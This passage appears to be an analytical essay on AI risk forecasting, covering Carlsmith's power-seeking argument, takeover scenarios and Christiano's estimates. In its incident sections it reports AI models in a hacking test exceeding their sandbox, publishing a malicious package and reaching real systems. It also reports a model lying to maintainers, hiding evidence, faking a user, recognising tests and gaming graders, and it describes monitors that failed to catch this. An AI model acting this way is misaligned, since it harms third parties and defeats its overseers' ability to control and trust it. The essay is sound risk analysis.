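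This would explain why OpenAI's scores climbed in 2024 and 2025 while its loss hardly moved, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. It would also mean that a burst of progress in pretraining could offset slower gains elsewhere and leave the overall rate of progress unchanged. If so, the steeper loss curve reflects a change in where the progress comes from and is weak evidence that OpenAI's models are improving faster overall. The note offers this as a possible explanation. Another possibility is that the benchmarks have become too easy to show the change.

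The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. Under gw's hypothesis, the decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has applied its backlog of methods and used its spare chips. If AI is finding the new methods, the decline should continue or steepen. OpenAI's chief scientist expects that AI could bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Such a burst would support the second explanation if it came without a matching rise in compute.

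### When a loop can sustain itself

An intelligence explosion requires more than an AI that doubles the pace of research once. For progress to keep up its pace on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of research effort must at least double the efficiency of AI systems. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling will take more research than the last, and if it takes more than twice as much, progress will slow.

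The table shows a simplified case in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and the number of AI researchers doubles at the end of each step. The first column gives the factor by which total research to date must grow for efficiency to double again.

| Growth in total research needed per doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | Accelerates |
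| 2x | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays steady |
| 3x | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | Slows down |

The middle row is the threshold, where r, Chan and colleagues' measure of returns, equals 1. When r is below 1, progress continues only if someone keeps adding chips or people, as in the scaling account.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a surprisingly high estimate of r. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind recent records. Both methods suggest that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, and that this figure has hardly changed since January 2025. If gains do not take more work as the program improves, r is far above 1. But the AI's estimates are very speculative, and the 16-hour figure leaves out the work of the rest of the field, whose ideas contributors could borrow.

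In the same contest, extra effort from agents yielded much less than extra effort from people. METR let each agent spend more than $10,000, but even the best achieved no more than people would have for about $3,000. METR compares this to picking apples when the picker can reach only some of the branches. An agent quickly collects the fruit within its reach, and a second agent of the same kind finds little left. Adding agents like these is not equivalent to doubling research effort, so the condition cannot hold until agents can find most of the kinds of improvement that people find.

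The other obstacle is the supply of chips for experiments. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace experimental compute. In one of their models it can, so a growing population of AI researchers could make progress on fixed chips by thinking harder about fewer experiments. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute are complements. The extra researchers would then mostly wait for chips, and the loop would stall however good they were. The same data fit both models, so the conclusion depends on which one is used.

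Whitfill has since returned to the question in a paper with Tom Cunningham on whether feedback from AI research could sustain itself. The evidence from 2026 cannot settle this, because people still do much of the work and the supply of chips is still growing fast. A doubled pace at one company is consistent with r being above or below 1.

### The weak singularity hypothesis

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the singularity*, argue that much of the case for concern holds even if this condition fails. They separate a strong singularity hypothesis, close to the one that Thorstad attacks, from a weak one. Both predict rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Only the strong version requires that progress keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people, so the weak version is compatible with a burst of progress that fades.

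Kirk-Giannini and Davidson claim that the weak version has better arguments in its favour, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It is easy to accept that the objections are weaker, because diminishing returns and bottlenecks eventually stop almost any process, but the weak version needs only a limited period of fast progress. Whether it is nearly as worrying depends on where that progress ends. If it stopped near the human level, companies could still run millions of capable copies, but there would be no vastly superior agent of the kind Bostrom's argument relies on. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson do not abandon the strong version, and they offer evidence and a mathematical model for the conditions under which growth in machine learning would accelerate.

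The weak hypothesis and the scaling reply both predict fast progress, but the weak hypothesis attributes it to AI's contribution to research, while the scaling reply attributes it to spending and human research, with or without AI's help. If AI proved useless at research, the weak hypothesis would fail, but the scaling reply could still be right. The scaling reply would fail instead if spending froze while AI was an excellent researcher, and the weak hypothesis could still be right.

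Scaling and AI-driven AI research are becoming hard to separate in practice. Any company rich enough to keep scaling will also use its best models for research, so a future with heavy spending and no AI-driven research is unlikely. A defender of the scaling argument can still use it to estimate the slowest plausible progress, since AI's help presumably doesn't slow research down. The argument is then that progress would be fast enough to be dangerous even without AI's help, and that any feedback loop makes matters worse.

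To make that argument, a defender has to extrapolate from a period in which AI contributed little to AI research. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, models would reach year-long programming tasks in about 1.9 years, barely later than at the 2026 pace. If reinforcement learning gave progress a one-time boost in those two years, the older seven-month doubling time is safer to use, and it gives 3.3 years.

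For longer forecasts, the scaling reply does reduce to the weak hypothesis. The forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* for the decade after parity depends on AI finding its own efficiency gains, and so would any forecast in which capability keeps growing at the present pace after growth in compute slows. A defender of such a forecast has to show that AI-driven research yields enough to make up for the slower growth in compute, and Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find applies directly to that claim.

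The expected slowdown in compute growth will help separate the two explanations. If chip production and finance limit the leading developers between 2028 and 2031, as current projections suggest, progress that depends on spending should slow too. If capability keeps growing at the same rate while compute grows more slowly, AI-driven research will be the most likely cause.

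## From capable systems to a probability of catastrophe

Even if the trend in capability continues, someone who makes the scaling reply still has to show that the resulting systems would be dangerous, that safeguards would fail and that the failure would amount to a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks this argument into steps and gives each one a probability. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans that take into account what power over people would make possible.

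The table gives his 2021 figures. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
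| This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Neither total is precise. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He warns that a long chain of steps can make the product too low, because people hesitate to put any single step near 100%. The chain is more useful for identifying which judgements matter than for the final number.

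Carlsmith does not mention self-improvement in any of the steps. He complains that people often assume existential risk requires a sudden jump in capability, one developer far ahead of the rest, or an intelligence explosion, and he assumes none of these. He notes that progress can be fast even if it stays on trend, is spread across several developers and does not depend on AI feedback loops. The scaling reply describes this kind of progress.

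### Losing control without a dominant machine

Thorstad objects that slower progress gives rivals time to compete, so no single system is likely to end up in charge. Carlsmith answers that people could lose control without any single system gaining it, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them even though no one person or government rules the world. He thinks the human position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable AI systems sought power in ways nobody intended and also did most of the world's scientific and economic work.

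AI systems without superior intelligence could still gain power through large numbers of cooperating copies, a route Bales and colleagues call supernumerosity. The best reason to expect copies to act together against people is that copies of one model have the same training, so they would all share any dangerous flaw. But Carlsmith cautions that a system can outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations, which will have AI of their own.

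Fast scaling would also work against a system that escaped from its developer. Training a better successor takes an enormous amount of compute, which the escaped system would have to steal, rent or buy while the developer kept training new models. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest models would have ten times the escaped system's time horizon after a year. That lead helps the defenders only if the newer models do what their developers want.

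Power that people hand over voluntarily could also be hard to recover, because taking work back from AI gets harder as rivals come to rely on AI too and as fewer people remember how to do the work. Carlsmith expects automated factories, power grids and weapons to be much easier for an AI system to control than ones that need human workers. In his extreme example, a system has made so many backup copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer.

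Rivalry between people, which Thorstad counts as a check on any would-be ruler, could become a weakness. Paul Christiano made this point in a November lecture, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. He said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies.

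Misuse does not require an AI to have dominance or goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. It cites a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and co-authors used a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models could also give untrained people step-by-step help. Someone would still have to make and spread the chemicals, which the demonstration did not test. Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, so misuse would add to his figure.

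### How much damage is enough

Thorstad argues that even an all-out nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe. This objection is harder to answer, and it is a strong argument against treating misuse as an extinction risk, since an attacker with a pathogen would have to do more lasting harm than such a war.

The argument is weaker against AI that seeks power. The damage from a bomb or a reactor is passive, as Carlsmith points out, but an AI system trying to keep its power would resist people's efforts to repair the damage. Humans could also permanently lose control without mass killing, because an AI system could gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by selling useful services.

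But Thorstad is right that Carlsmith says little to support the step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment. Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion by one estimate that Carlsmith cites. That is sixteen times the damage required by the previous step of his argument, and people recovered from it. Lowering the probability of the disempowerment step from 40% to 5%, with everything else unchanged, gives a total of 0.6%. Faster scaling alone cannot make up for this, because even if APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, the total would be only 1%.

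### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Criminals and other attackers already use AI for some of the things that misuse scenarios describe. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, scams and biological misuse. These reports show that people attempt such misuse and that a developer can catch some of it, but they can't show how many attempts the developer missed.

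The evidence about AI systems acting on their own is more detailed. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. By September it had searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents in total.

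In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models then broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model needed an email address, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number required to register one. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on PyPI (the public repository that supplies most Python software) and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to reach a security company's database.

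The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the episode as a simulation. Anthropic tested that explanation by rerunning the model from points partway through, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning favoured whatever interpretation let it continue.

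These cases bear on the premise that safeguards will lag, because they show that correction is working but incomplete. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement, but it found no single cause of the original problem.

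The same cases are weak evidence that the models were seeking power. Each run involved one copy of a model working on its assigned task. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

A separate incident complicates the finding about concealment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave it access. Christiano described what appears to be the same episode in his lectures. In his account, as told in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers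 obstructed it, the model lied to them, hid evidence and created a fake user to vouch for the code.

If that account is accurate, a model has already deceived people to finish a task. That makes it more plausible that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep that power against determined opposition, and no incident so far has come close to causing $1 trillion of damage. Estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent loss of control still rely almost entirely on argument rather than measurement.

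### The case that people will have time

A sceptic can accept that all of these incidents happened and still think catastrophe unlikely. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would see systems fail in alarming ways, stop building systems like them and work on solutions. The incidents of 2026 fit this description fairly well. They did limited harm, the developers disclosed them, and Anthropic added monitors and tests in response.

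History provides some support. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too far. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more countries with nuclear weapons than there are now, and scientists have largely refrained from cloning people. He expects a serious AI failure to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Future systems would also face better defences than exist today, including other AI systems that work as intended. Swoboda and colleagues list a related argument, that there are checkpoints at which people can intervene, among the three most common objections to existential risk in the popular media.

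The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies need longer to build useful products from it, and organisations need longer still to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A high test score is therefore a poor guide to how much power a system will gain. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. Against misuse, they would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

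The gap that Naam found between benchmark tasks and work inside companies supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption. But in a later joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, they agreed that a system able to do nearly all intellectual work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. Part of their disagreement with defenders of the scaling reply is therefore about whether scaling will produce such a system soon.

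Slow adoption limits how much power people hand over to AI, because each hospital, bank or army has to decide to use it. It protects people less against misuse, since an attacker needs nobody's approval, and least against a failure inside a company like Anthropic, where AI already writes most of the code.

Carlsmith also doubts that warnings would be enough, even if capability grew gradually. Some fixes only hide a fault. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Gibbs reports Christiano as saying that models can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

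Some developers might also see the danger and continue anyway because they expect their competitors to. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. AI resembles climate change in that many competitors profit from continuing, but it may be more like nuclear power in that a failure could be sudden and easy to trace. Which comparison fits better depends partly on whether a frightening but survivable accident comes first, and there may be no such accident.

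### Where speed enters the estimate

In July 2025, Brookings concluded that there was "plenty of time," a conclusion that depended on the belief that generally intelligent AI was remote. The speed of AI progress also matters in Carlsmith's chain because it affects when APS systems arrive and how long people have to correct their failures. It has little effect on whether companies want such systems or whether losing control of them would be a catastrophe.

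The next table shows one way to put this into numbers. The 2021 column is Carlsmith's, and the others are illustrations in which the trend either continues until APS systems arrive or breaks well before then.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | If the trend holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 40% |
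| Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Total | 5.1% | 14.6% | 1.9% |

Raising the first step from 65% to 100% to reflect earlier arrival, with no other changes, brings the total to only 7.9%. Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the assumption that fast progress makes failures harder to correct.

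There are good reasons for that assumption. A hundredfold increase in time horizon takes two years at the present doubling time and almost four at the old one, so people would have about half as long between early warnings and much more capable systems. Warnings also take time to find. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents in August 2026, seven months after it happened, and at the present pace time horizons nearly quadruple in that time.

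Faster scaling also widens the gap between competitors. At the present pace, a developer six months ahead has models with about 3.2 times its rival's time horizon, compared with 1.8 times at the old pace. This answers part of Thorstad's objection about dominance, though a threefold lead is far smaller than the one Bostrom describes, in which one project leaves all others behind.

The table holds the difficulty of building safe systems constant, which probably understates the effect of speed. Carlsmith gave that step 40%, noting that fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. Researchers would have far less time if the systems arrived around 2030.

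With the totals rounded to 15% if the trend holds and 2% if it doesn't, a 60% chance that it holds gives an overall risk of 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2%, or 9.8%. A 20% chance gives 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2%, or 4.6%. Someone who thinks the ability to complete year-long programming tasks is enough for danger might choose the higher figure. Someone who thinks danger requires the ability to run an organisation for months might choose the lower one, since the curve would then have to continue well past the expected slowdown in compute.

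So if a critic lowers a defender's confidence in the trend by two-thirds, the risk estimate falls by about half. How much this matters depends on the other two numbers.

| Risk if the trend holds | Risk if it fails | Total, trend 60% likely | Total, trend 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 2% | 30.8% | 11.6% |

In the third row, doubts about the trend barely change the result, because the forecaster expects danger however fast AI advances. MIRI's leaders reason in roughly this way, though with much higher numbers. In the last row, the forecaster thinks the trend will probably fail but still has a higher estimate than the forecaster in the first row, who is more confident in the trend. Disagreement about how dangerous the systems would be can therefore affect the estimates more than disagreement about how soon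 they will arrive.

### What Christiano's warning rests on

Christiano's own estimates are far higher than Carlsmith's. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. When he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by this Christiano meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip", but he hopes governments will intervene and make the real figure lower.

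A week later, in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave figures for the coming year. He put the risk of takeover nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence arriving within the year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence, once built, would take over.

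Carlsmith's original 5% comes to about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2070, so Christiano's figure for one year is about a hundred times higher. An even spread is unrealistic, because most of the danger would come after the relevant systems existed. The two estimates differ mainly in the timing of those systems. Carlsmith gave them a 65% chance of being possible within half a century, and Christiano thinks they may be months away.

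Scaling is only part of his reason for expecting them so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the increasing automation of AI development, which then rapidly adds to the quality and quantity of research labour. His September statement on joining OpenAI's board also referred to "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes the scenario that follows, in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself outside the company, and spreads until billions of copies control the internet's infrastructure and can overthrow the government.

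*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results make it more plausible that AI can do original research. But proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, is weak evidence that AI has the skills in secrecy, persuasion and logistics that a takeover would also require.

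Someone who doubts the feedback loop can therefore lower the one-year estimate. If they put the chance of superintelligence within the year at 5% instead of one in three, and keep the 30% chance of takeover if it arrives, the risk falls to 1.5%, which is still very high for a single year.

The rest of Christiano's argument does not depend on a feedback loop, because the problems he describes would be just as serious in systems built through spending and human research. He worries that training rewards high scores instead of actually being helpful, and that models learn to game the grading. In his view, no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Much of the risk he sees lies beyond the first year, and at the present pace models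 would reach year-long programming tasks in under two years. Part of his three-year estimate could therefore hold without an accelerating loop, although AI's help with research may already contribute to the present pace.

He proposes that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year, and he admits that few people share this view. Companies could keep buying chips during such a pause. The pause would remove much of the near-term danger if that danger comes mainly from AI-driven research. If it comes mainly from growth in compute, models would keep improving during the pause, but more slowly.
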